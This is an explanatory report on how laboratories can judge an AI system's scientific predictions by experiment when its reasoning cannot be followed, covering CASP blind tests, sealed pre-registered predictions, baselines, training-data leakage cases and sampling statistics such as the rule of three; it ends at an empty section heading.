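# Testing an AI's scientific predictions by experiment when its reasoning cannot be checked

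## What it means to test predictions instead of reasoning

An AI system can reach a scientific conclusion through reasoning that no person can follow. Experimental spot-checking is one way to decide how far to believe such a system. Scientists test some of its predictions in the laboratory, rather than examining its reasoning, and use the results to judge the untested predictions. A prediction here is a statement about the result of an observation, fixed before the predictor knows that result.

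Suppose an AI system predicts 10,000 three-dimensional protein structures that nobody has measured. The predictions come from an enormous amount of arithmetic in a neural network, without an argument that a biologist could read and criticise. A laboratory has the resources to measure only thirty of the structures. If 28 of them match the predictions, the laboratory has learned something about those thirty, but it is much less clear what it can justifiably believe about the other 9,970 or about the system's other outputs.

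### Three ways to gain confidence in a conclusion

Someone who wants to know whether a conclusion is true can follow the reasoning that led to it, check a formal proof of it, or test what it implies.

Scientists can mostly follow each other's reasoning, and early AI let them do the same with machines. DENDRAL, a 1965 program that worked out molecular structures from mass spectra, used explicit rules that anyone could inspect to generate candidates and eliminate those that didn't fit. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with today's language-model agents, which reach conclusions in ways that people largely can't inspect. The reasons a language model gives when asked may be rationalisations after the fact, as *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) concedes. It argues that human scientists can't reliably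 introspect either, and that reasons are useful because they let a community evaluate claims and locate disagreements. That seems right, but it only helps where people can follow the reasons.

When a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, nobody needs to follow the reasoning, because a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check every step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats proof assistants as the purest case of trustworthy verification because the result depends only on the checker and not on the model's assessment of its own work.

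Claims about the physical world can't be verified by formal proof in this way. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to prove things from (quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not even consistent with each other), and translating an informal scientific statement into a formal one can introduce errors. A simpler reason is that a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so measurement is needed to show whether those premises describe a particular protein in a particular solution. Some programs can do part of the checking. AI-Descartes, for example, uses a theorem prover to check whether a candidate formula follows from known theory. But Cornelio and colleagues say that such methods apply only to specific kinds of problem in the physical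 sciences, and a formula that passes still contains any errors that come from the theory.

An experiment can test a prediction without anyone checking the reasoning behind it. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, cite the classic example of Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict the density and atomic weight of gallium years before anyone isolated the element. Measurement then settled whether he was right. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that "nature is honest", meaning that experiments may be noisy and hard to interpret, but the physical world is not trying to mislead the experimenter. However, whoever or whatever picks the predictions to be tested could still do so.

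### Protein structures and how laboratories measure them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are small molecules of twenty standard kinds. A typical chain contains a few hundred of them. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can bind to and so what it does. A protein structure is a description of that shape, in practice a file that lists the position of each atom.

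Most known structures come from X-ray crystallography. RCSB PDB's *Guide to Understanding PDB Data* describes the steps. RCSB PDB is the US organisation that runs the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures. Experimenters purify the protein and grow it into a crystal, in which a vast number of copies line up in the same orientation. They then direct an intense X-ray beam at the crystal, whose electrons scatter it into a pattern of spots. A detector records how bright each spot is but not the phase of the wave (where the wave is in its cycle), so crystallographers have to infer the phases by other methods. They use brightness and phase together to calculate an electron density map, a three-dimensional contour map of where the electrons are. Finally, they fit atoms into the map to produce the atomic model that other people download and call "the structure".

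So the experimental structure used to check a prediction is partly an interpretation. The diffraction data usually aren't enough to place every atom, so crystallographers also rely on the known order of the amino acids and the usual lengths and angles of chemical bonds. Flexible stretches of the chain sit in slightly different places in different copies of the protein, so their density is spread out and often doesn't appear in the map. Two figures help readers judge the result. The resolution measures how much detail the data contain, and the R-value measures how well the finished model agrees with the recorded spots.

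AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence, without anyone having to crystallize the protein. It was trained on the measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, and its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures. King classes it as a predictor rather than an "AI scientist" because people chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

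AlphaFold estimates the accuracy of its own predictions, giving each amino acid in the chain a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT ("predicted local distance difference test"). The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) training page *pLDDT* describes the score as an estimate of how well the predicted distances within each neighbourhood of the protein would agree with an experimental structure. Above 90, both the backbone of the chain and the side groups attached to it are typically accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side groups are out of place. A score below 50 means either that the region has no fixed shape in nature or that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict its shape, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

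pLDDT is a local score, so two halves of a protein can both score above 90 while their position relative to each other is wrong. AlphaFold can also give a high score to a shape that the protein takes only under certain conditions. EMBL-EBI gives the example of 4E-BP2, for which AlphaFold predicts a helical shape with high confidence. In nature, 4E-BP2 takes that shape only when it is bound to a partner, and the bound structure was in AlphaFold's training set. Still, pLDDT estimates agreement with a measurement, so experimenters can test the score as well as the structure.

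### What one experiment can answer

Say the laboratory crystallises one of its 10,000 proteins and the density map fits the predicted structure. It might want that result to answer any of three questions:

- Is this prediction true?
- How often is this predictor right?
- Is the predictor's reasoning sound?

One careful experiment nearly settles whether a single prediction is true, within the limits of the resolution and for the conditions in the crystal, but it is very weak evidence of the predictor's overall accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires a track record (a list of tested predictions with their results, failures included) and a reference class, the set of predictions to which the observed rate is meant to apply. If the laboratory tested only rigid proteins because those crystallise well, it has measured the predictor's accuracy only on rigid proteins.

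The experiment tests the soundness of the reasoning even less directly. A system could predict the right structure by recalling a closely related one from its training data, by using a rule of thumb that happens to work, or by actual physical reasoning, and the density map would look the same in each case.

There is direct evidence that AI agents can succeed at scientific tasks without reasoning soundly. Ríos-García and colleagues ran language-model agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains and labelled the steps in a sample of their written reasoning. The agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of these traces, and revised a belief because something had refuted it in only 26%. Unused evidence was most common, at 82%, in procedural tasks such as setting up molecular simulations, where the best agents came close to the maximum score, so grading only the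 answers would not have revealed the problem. The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS) are well behind the current frontier and I wouldn't apply the percentages to newer ones, but the difference between grading answers and grading reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

The reverse experiment is to supply an explanation and see whether forecasts improve. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model forecast how a given change to a machine-learning model would alter its performance, sometimes from a bare description and sometimes with an AI-written explanation of why the change should work. On 72 cases built from Tox21, a collection of chemical toxicity assays, the explanations made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. The gap between two forecasts of the same case shrank by 64.5%, while the mean error was 0.0206 without the explanation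 and 0.0204 with it. In a separate control, a mechanism written by the researchers did reduce the error, so the forecaster could use a good explanation when it had one. These computational experiments leave the benefit of AI explanations unconfirmed, but they do not show that there is none.

### Whether testing is enough

At the 2026 Lindau Nobel Laureate Meeting, Klara Bonneau, who works on neural-network models of proteins, asked whether scientists can or should learn to trust predictions they cannot trace. *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, replied that science has faced this problem before. Crystallographers find conditions that make a protein crystallise without fully understanding why they work, and they use the crystals anyway. For Jumper, trust begins with demanding tests. Scientists need to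 know which data the developers used for training, which they held back, and whether the test cases resemble the problems that real users will bring. He also wants tests on future data, because models are trained on past data and then used on later problems.

For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields*, Morris (2023) interviewed twenty scientists, many of whom defined trust as something to measure. They would count the share of correct predictions, compare it with a baseline such as human experts, and build up a record over time. A geophysicist thought that no person might ever be able to understand the best models of some phenomena, and that scientists should use them if they predict accurately. An economist disagreed, at least about surprising claims, for which he would want an explanation. A physicist said he didn't trust many of his colleagues either,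 since almost anyone has the wrong intuition at times. All twenty worked at least part-time for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Morris warns that they may be more favourable to the technology than their peers.

Cornelio and colleagues think matching results is too weak a standard. A common way of training language models rewards a correct final answer and ignores the steps, and models do reach correct answers through incorrect steps. Cornelio and colleagues write that "plausibility without proof cannot serve as the foundation of knowledge." Their definition of verification includes checking a hypothesis against data, but they worry about formulas that fit the data in hand and fail everywhere else.

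A look-up table is an extreme case of prediction without explanation. It reproduces every entry it contains but cannot predict a case it doesn't contain. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses this example to argue that trusting a model outside its training data often requires an explanation that connects the patterns the model favours to what physicists know about the subject. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the related problem that if nobody can follow a theory, nobody can argue about it, extend it, or know when it fails.

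Jumper has a partial reply. People told him that AlphaFold could not predict a "novel fold", a shape unlike those already known, because it was novel. He said that in tests, AlphaFold predicted proteins labelled as novel folds about as accurately as the rest. This is good evidence against the idea that an unexplained model can only repeat its training examples, but getting that evidence required tests on novel folds.

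The disagreement seems to depend on which predictions someone wants to use. If the laboratory drew its thirty proteins at random from the 10,000 and wants to know about the rest, the test results are direct evidence, and an explanation is helpful but not necessary. If it wants to use the same system's claims about how those proteins behave at temperatures where nobody has measured them, the thirty results help much less. The laboratory then needs further tests or some understanding of why the predictions work.

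### How much AI systems now do on their own

King's survey describes systems that already cover much of the scientific process. Co-Scientist uses several AI agents to generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Robin proposes experiments, interprets the data and updates its hypotheses, but people still do the physical work. Self-driving laboratories choose experiments and carry them out with robots, but people set the question and the range of possible actions. In August 2026, King judged that no existing system matched the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

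Cory-Wright writes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that hypotheses are now produced faster than they can be checked, because laboratory experiments and clinical trials can't speed up at the same rate. Records of how AI systems reached their results are also often incomplete. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, most of them for computational research, and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

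Tu and colleagues gave thirteen configurations of recent AI agents descriptions of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and asked them to rank the candidates in each by the outcome the laboratory had measured. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The best configuration averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks. That score depends partly on the choice of tasks, since the team selected many of them for difficulty, judged mainly by how GPT-6 Astra did in pilot runs. Twelve of the thirteen configurations did significantly better than chance on a further 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, which were not selected for difficulty.

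The agents' rankings also agreed more with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The models shared many of their mistakes on these tasks, so a second model's agreement would have been weak evidence that the first was right. This matters for the proposal in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that teams of differing models should check one another's work.

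## Turning the AI's output into predictions that can fail

The prediction "protein X binds protein Y" is too vague to test, because almost any two proteins stick together a little if the solution is concentrated enough. An experimenter who wanted to report success could do so after nearly any measurement. Someone therefore has to write down, before the experiment, which results would count as a failure.

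### Fixing the prediction

The steps, in order, are:

1. State the observable, the quantity that the laboratory will measure.
2. State the conditions of the measurement.
3. Set the tolerance, the range of results that counts as a hit.
4. Name the baseline, a simpler method that the AI has to beat.
5. Record the date of commitment and the exact version of the AI system.
6. Seal the prediction so that nobody can alter it.
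7. Have someone else run the experiment and score it.

For the binding claim, the usual observable is the dissociation constant, K_D. If [Y] is the concentration of unattached Y in the solution, then

share of X molecules with a Y attached = [Y] / ([Y] + K_D)

so K_D is the concentration of Y at which half of the X molecules are occupied, and a smaller K_D means tighter binding. With a K_D of 20 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre), 180 nM of Y occupies 90% of X. With a K_D of 1 millimolar, which is 50,000 times larger, the same amount of Y occupies about 0.02%. Both count as "binding" if the claim has no number in it.

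K_D also changes with temperature, acidity and salt. If the prediction leaves these out, the AI's developers can blame the buffer after any failure. The tolerance needs to be wider than the scatter between repeated measurements, but much narrower than the range a guess could cover. Protein pairs have K_D values from below a nanomolar to above a millimolar, so a hit range of 4 to 100 nM still leaves most of the possible results as failures. One more problem is that a protein that sticks to everything would pass, so the prediction should include a control protein that X does not bind. The finished version might read:

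> Protein X (sequence attached) binds protein Y with a K_D between 4 and 100 nM, measured as the median of three surface plasmon resonance runs at 25 °C, pH 7.4 and 150 mM sodium chloride. Under the same conditions, X shows no detectable binding to protein Z at 1,000 nM. Any other result, including failure to produce soluble X, is a miss. The baseline prediction is that X binds Y with a K_D of 900 nM, the same as its closest relative with a published measurement. This prediction was committed on 1 October 2026, before the laboratory ordered either protein.

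Surface plasmon resonance fixes one protein to a thin gold film and detects the other sticking to it from a change in reflected light. The laboratory counted a case as a miss if X wouldn't dissolve. It could reasonably have left such cases out instead, but it was important that it chose before it knew how many there would be.

The simplest way to seal the prediction is to give the file to someone with no stake in the result. Otherwise the predictor can use a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. The predictor publishes the string immediately and the file after the experiment, so that anyone can check that the two match. If the prediction is short, an outsider could discover it early by hashing every plausible answer until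 one matched, so the file should also include some random text.

Sealing a prediction fixes its content and date, but the predictor could still have already known the answer. Someone could also seal ten contradictory predictions and open only the right one, so the number of sealed files has to be public too.

Ideally, the people who run the experiment don't know the prediction. Fitting a K_D to a binding curve involves choices, such as which runs to discard, and someone who knows the hoped-for answer may choose differently. In crystallography the prediction can affect the measurement more directly, because experimenters often use a predicted structure to estimate the missing phases initially. The final model may then be biased towards the prediction wherever the data are weak.

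### How CASP runs a blind test

In a blind test, the predictor commits to an answer without access to the experimental result. CASP (2026), the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run blind tests of protein structure prediction every two years since 1994 and is probably the best model for designing new ones.

CASP's targets come from crystallographers and other structural biologists, who offer the organisers structures they expect to solve soon. They must keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference material and the Protein Data Bank until the modelling is over. In return, CASP invites them to co-author papers in a special journal issue. The organisers have collected about 1,300 targets this way over sixteen rounds.

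The organisers then publish each target's sequence, but not its shape, and research groups submit their models by a deadline. In the current round, CASP17, the organisers first release protein complexes without saying how many copies of each chain they contain, and later release them again with that information. They can therefore use the same target to test separately whether a group can work out the complex's composition and whether it can model the structure once it knows the composition.

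After the deadline, independent assessors compare the models with the measured structures. Assessors can't compete in the parts of the experiment they judge, and participants can't contact them directly. Every group must also submit a description of its method, or the assessors won't recognize its results.

In CASP16, in 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets. The 2026 round is still under way:

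| Date in 2026 | Step in CASP17 |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Registration opens |
| 27 April to 1 May | Organisers release the first targets |
| 10 July | Last day for experimenters to offer a target |
| 31 July | Last day for releasing targets |
| 1 September | Experimenters' data due |
| 11 September | Prediction season over (the original plan was 31 August) |
| August to October | Assessors evaluate the models |
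| 29 November | Results due online, the day before the conference |

This is close to the test on future data that Jumper asked for. The answers mostly don't exist when the developers train their models, and the predictions are on the organisers' server before the answers arrive. But the dates have to suit the speed of the experiments. Some RNA structures are now so quick to measure that the organisers planned a shorter prediction window for them.

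CASP departs from the procedure above by not fixing all of its scoring in advance. The assessors start from the criteria of earlier rounds but may add new measures. Where possible, they also score the models by the old criteria, so readers can see how much the change mattered. With a hundred groups under the same rules, a lenient criterion helps everyone and probably does little harm to the ranking. A laboratory testing a single AI system has no other entrants for comparison, so it has more reason to fix its criteria beforehand.

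### Why the baseline matters

Suppose the laboratory from the previous section finds that 28 of its 30 predicted structures are right. A biologist then tries the old method of copying the shape of the most similar known protein, and gets 27 right. The AI's correct structures are still useful to anyone who needs them, but the old method would have produced nearly as many. The result therefore gives little reason to trust the AI on proteins with no known relatives, where there is no similar shape to copy.

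A correct prediction is much stronger evidence of skill on a hard protein than on an easy one. Suppose that on easy proteins the simple method, or an AI with no skill beyond it, is right 90% of the time, and a skilled AI is right 95% of the time. One correct prediction then multiplies the odds that the AI is skilled by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. On hard proteins, where the figures might be 10% and 60%, one correct prediction multiplies the odds by 6, which makes it about as much evidence as thirty correct predictions on easy proteins.

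As a rule of thumb, CASP's organisers now consider a structure probably too easy to be a target if AlphaFold 3, a more recent version of AlphaFold, can already produce a high-quality model of it. Comparisons with baselines have also weakened some claims. In CASP16 and a later public competition, deep-learning methods for predicting RNA and DNA structures usually did no better than classical ones, although developers have said that deep learning solved the problem.

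A headline result can look impressive mainly because it has no baseline. *Claude accelerates protein design*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports an experiment in which Claude models designed binders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target protein. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, though Anthropic reported the results itself (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*). Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), success meant at least one confirmed binder for the target, and the laboratories confirmed 354 binders among 1,320 designs.

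That is an average of 88 designs per target. If each design had an independent 10% chance of working, all 88 would fail for only about one in 10,000 targets (0.9 to the power of 88). Targets differ greatly in difficulty, so the chances aren't independent and total failure is more likely than that. Even so, an ordinary method with that many attempts might well have succeeded on 14 of 15.

The success rate per design is more informative. Enterprise DNA reports 22% to 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with 10% to 15% in typical protein design work. That difference is real if the targets were of typical difficulty. Running a standard method on the same 15 targets, in the same laboratories, would have made that assumption unnecessary. The Next Web also reports that Claude's designs beat those of human experts on some targets, which is better evidence if both worked on the same problem under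 the same rules.

### Leakage

All of this assumes that there was no leakage, meaning that the AI did not have the answer, or a strong hint of it, before making the prediction. The obvious source of leakage is the training data, but hints can also come from documents supplied with the question, a web search during the task, or the wording of a question written by someone who knows the answer.

A prediction that agrees with the measurement is true even if the answer leaked to the AI. But that success doesn't show how reliable the AI's other predictions are, because the AI won't have had the answers to those.

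#### Google's AI co-scientist and the phage tails

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic-resistance genes between bacteria. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports that cf-PICIs turn up in more than 200 bacterial species, which was puzzling because they can build the head of a virus to hold their DNA but lack the tail they need to infect anything. Experiments by Penadés and his colleagues showed that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets them enter species they could not otherwise reach.

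Before publishing this, the team put the question to Co-Scientist, Google's hypothesis-generating system. Validating an AI's hypothesis can take decades, so they chose a question they had already answered through years of experiments but had not yet published (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*). They gave the system a short description of the problem and some published background. Within 48 hours it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first was that the elements take phage tails. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no (Newser, *In 48 Hours, AI Tool Matches Decade of Superbug Research*).

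ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) quotes the critic David Gerard, who pointed out that Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team containing a version of the hypothesis. That paper described how these elements steal phage tails to spread. Penadés has agreed that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and credits the system with putting the bits together. A summary on the site HEAL Security therefore goes too far in concluding that the AI was guaranteed to have had no prior knowledge to draw on.

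The objection makes this a weaker achievement than the first reports suggested, but it is still an achievement. The researchers had the 2023 paper too, since they wrote it, but at the time they believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back. Ignoring a mistaken assumption can be useful, but an assistant might ignore correct ones just as readily, and a single question can't show how often it does.

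Comparing 48 hours with a decade is also misleading, because the researchers spent much of the decade on experiments and Co-Scientist did none. RBC-Ukraine reports that the researchers say the AI made no independent discovery.

The test meets the most difficult requirement of the procedure, since the full answer was unpublished. But the people who posed the question and judged the match already knew the answer, and there was no baseline. To get one, the team could have given the 2023 paper and the same question to a few microbiologists outside the group, or to an ordinary language model, and counted how many ranked tails first. The result supports trusting Co-Scientist to suggest good hypotheses when the pieces are already in the literature, but it is much weaker evidence for questions where they are not.

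The other four hypotheses may turn out to be the better test, because nobody knew whether they were correct when the system produced them. RBC-Ukraine reports that they pointed to lines of research the biologists had not considered and are now investigating by experiment.

#### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, announced the first discovery from the company's new biology laboratory and credited it to Claude working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes over 21 hours, narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20, and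 wrote a report on each.

One agent flagged a phage reverse transcriptase whose gene sits beside a second gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The row resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the system ART. Its scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs, as CRISPR repeats do. Nobody knows yet what ART does, and other scientists have not reviewed the preprint.

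According to *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, a Reuters-based report in The Indian Express, Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and the second protein. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and Anthropic did not claim it was new.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this within days. He told Carl Zimmer, in the New York Times report *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that his group had studied the same systems for four years and had found the repeats and the second protein more than a year earlier. The group had published none of this, but he had used Claude for much of the work and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. His group had also shared with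 Claude its analysis of the 2022 experiment that Claude's agents later retrieved as evidence. He doubted that the agents could have found such rare systems so quickly unaided, and feared that Anthropic had trained later models on his material.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre accepts that he can't prove otherwise, and that coincidences happen when everyone in a field does similar work. Some evidence supports coincidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. An organised search through 200,000 enzymes could also turn up a rare one.

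Zimmer's report contains two other possible sources of a hint, neither of which involves training on private conversations. A company that Mestre had advised applied for a patent in 2023 covering reverse transcriptases that included the ones he had found. Patent offices normally publish applications after about 18 months, so part of the answer may have been public. And Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field already knew about these systems. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from but did not publish their exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how far the instructions narrowed the search.

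The dispute does not affect the laboratory result. The repeats produce short RNAs whether or not Claude had seen Mestre's drafts, and his group's work makes it more likely that the system is real. The dispute does weaken Claude's novelty claim. Shipman says that he and his colleagues had been talking with Mestre about these systems for years, and records reviewed by the New York Times seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. Whether Claude can find such systems without a hint is still unknown, and that matters most to anyone deciding how seriously to take the other 19 candidates.

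Anthropic could help settle much of this by publishing the prompts and the agents' logs, or by letting an outside auditor search the training data for Mestre's sequences and phrases. It could also repeat the original search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his findings, although an older model might fail just because it was less capable.

A similar dispute arose in mathematics the same month. Zimmer reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used OpenAI's models while working on a problem that the company then claimed to have solved, and that OpenAI denied training on his conversations. Scientists now do so much of their work with AI systems that an AI's developer may already have received an unpublished answer. A laboratory that wants to keep its results for a blind test should keep them out of AI assistants, or at least record which assistants received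 them and when. CASP's confidentiality rule for experimenters lists papers, preprints, database releases and conference material, but not conversations with an AI.

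## How many predictions to test, and what a passed sample shows

Suppose the laboratory has sealed its list of 10,000 predictions and decided how to score them, and it has enough money to test sixty. It draws the sixty at random, and all of them pass. Hundreds of the remaining predictions could still be wrong, even though this result looks like strong evidence that the AI is nearly always right.

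### The rule of three

Let p be the share of the whole list that is wrong. A prediction drawn at random passes with probability 1 − p, so n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. (This treats every draw as coming from the full list, which makes almost no difference when the sample is a small part of it.) By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

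(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. With 60 passed tests, the bound is about 5% (4.9% without the approximation), so nearly 500 of the 10,000 predictions could be wrong.

The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement.

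The length of the list hardly affects the bound. If 60 structures drawn from the 200 million in AlphaFold's database all passed, the bound would also be 5%, but that would allow for up to 10 million wrong structures.

If some tests fail, the 3 in the formula rises to roughly 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One failure in 60 tests raises the bound to just under 8%, and two raise it to about 10%. The laboratory at the start of this report had two failures in 30 tests. Its observed error rate was 7%, but its upper bound is nearly 20%, which would mean almost 2,000 wrong structures out of 10,000.

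A laboratory should allow for some failures when it chooses the sample size. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time has only a 30% chance of passing 60 tests in a row (0.98 to the power of 60). A laboratory that accepts no failures will usually reject this AI, even though a 2% error rate may be good enough for its purposes. A larger sample with a few permitted failures separates good predictors from bad ones more reliably.

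#### The bound is not a best estimate

The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with the test results. The most likely rate is usually much lower, and how much lower depends on what the laboratory knew beforehand.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Someone who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and gave that expectation the weight of 28 patients, would get an estimate of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%. Someone who started by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would get an upper bound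 of about 3/(n + 1), which is almost exactly the rule of three.

An AI system's equivalent of the old agent's record would be earlier blind tests on similar predictions. Without them, it's hard to justify an estimate much more optimistic than the rule of three gives.

Treating the upper bound as an estimate can also make a later calculation less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. At that rate, the chance that she had the disorder is about 2%. Winkler and his co-authors' best estimate of the false-positive rate was 1 in 14,000, which raises the chance to about 5%. Assuming a higher false-positive rate therefore made her result look less serious. Similarly, a laboratory that used the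 upper bound on an AI's false-alarm rate would take the AI's warning that a compound is toxic less seriously than if it used the best estimate.

### Finding a rare error

An upper bound on the error rate is useful to someone who will pick one prediction from the list and can accept a 5% chance that it's wrong. It's less useful to someone who needs many predictions to all be right. If the error rate is 5% and a project depends on 20 predictions, all 20 are right only 36% of the time.

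A passed sample is even less useful to someone worried about one particular error. If 60 of 10,000 predictions are chosen at random for testing, any given prediction has a 0.6% chance of being included. Even if 100 of the predictions are bad, each test has a 99% chance of picking a good one, so 60 tests miss all the bad ones about 55% of the time.

| Random tests, all passed | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance that the sample includes one given error | Chance of missing all of 100 errors |
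|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 74% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% | under 0.01% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single error, the laboratory would have to test 9,500 of the 10,000 predictions.

Developers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, its developers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death, according to a figure from the research organisation RAND reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded in the RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

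So random sampling is likely to catch common errors but miss rare ones, however serious. If an error in one prediction could kill someone, the laboratory should test that prediction directly instead of relying on the random sample to include it.

### Why a few random checks are enough for some proofs

Computer scientists can rewrite a mathematical proof so that a verifier who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is, has a good chance of noticing if the argument is false. The rewritten proof is called a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. According to *On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, an account of the research of one of the people who proved that this is possible, the check works even if the proof's writer did everything possible to hide the mistake. The verifier can make the chance of being fooled as small as they like by repeating the check.

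Checking random lines wouldn't work on an ordinary proof, because a single false line can sit among a million correct ones. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) states that random consistency checks can reveal errors if one is careful about the format of the proof. The proof has to be encoded so that any error spreads over the whole text.

The Hadamard encoding is one of the simplest. There are about a million ways to select bits from a text of 20 bits (0s and 1s), and the encoding is a table that records whether each selection contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Changing one bit of the text changes the entry for every selection that includes it, which is half of the table. Ten randomly chosen entries would therefore all miss a one-bit error only about once in a thousand times.

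The verifier has no correct table to compare with, so it checks entries against each other. For example, if two selections have no bits in common, the entry for the two combined must be odd when exactly one of their separate entries is odd, and even otherwise. A table that passes nearly all random checks of this kind must be close to the encoding of some text. The verifier then needs more random checks to find out whether that text is a valid proof. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2026) constructs a verifier along these lines from two encodings, one of them a variant of Hadamard's. Each encoding has a test of whether a table is close to the right form and a procedure for recovering correct values from a slightly damaged table.

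A list of predictions about nature has no such encoding. The AI can be wrong about protein 4,812 and still be right about protein 77. It could write out its list as a Hadamard table, but a few random checks would then show only that the table encodes a single consistent list, not that the list is true. The verifier of a proof knows the rules that the proof must follow, whereas nobody knows the shapes of the 10,000 proteins. The laboratory would have to measure every structure before it could make a table in which one wrong structure spoiled half of the entries.

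A few measurements can sometimes test many predictions. If all 10,000 predictions come from one equation with one constant in it, a wrong value for the constant shifts all of them, and a handful of precise measurements will probably expose it. This doesn't help with a neural network, which can be wrong about one protein and right about a similar one. Experimenters can also pool some tests. If the AI predicts that 100 compounds have no effect on an enzyme, the laboratory can mix small amounts of all 100 and test the mixture. If the mixture has no effect, that is evidence for all 100 predictions, provided that dilution doesn't hide a weak effect and that no compound cancels out another. Pooling suits predictions that nothing will happen, but it can't check 100 different protein structures.

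### Correcting the AI's average

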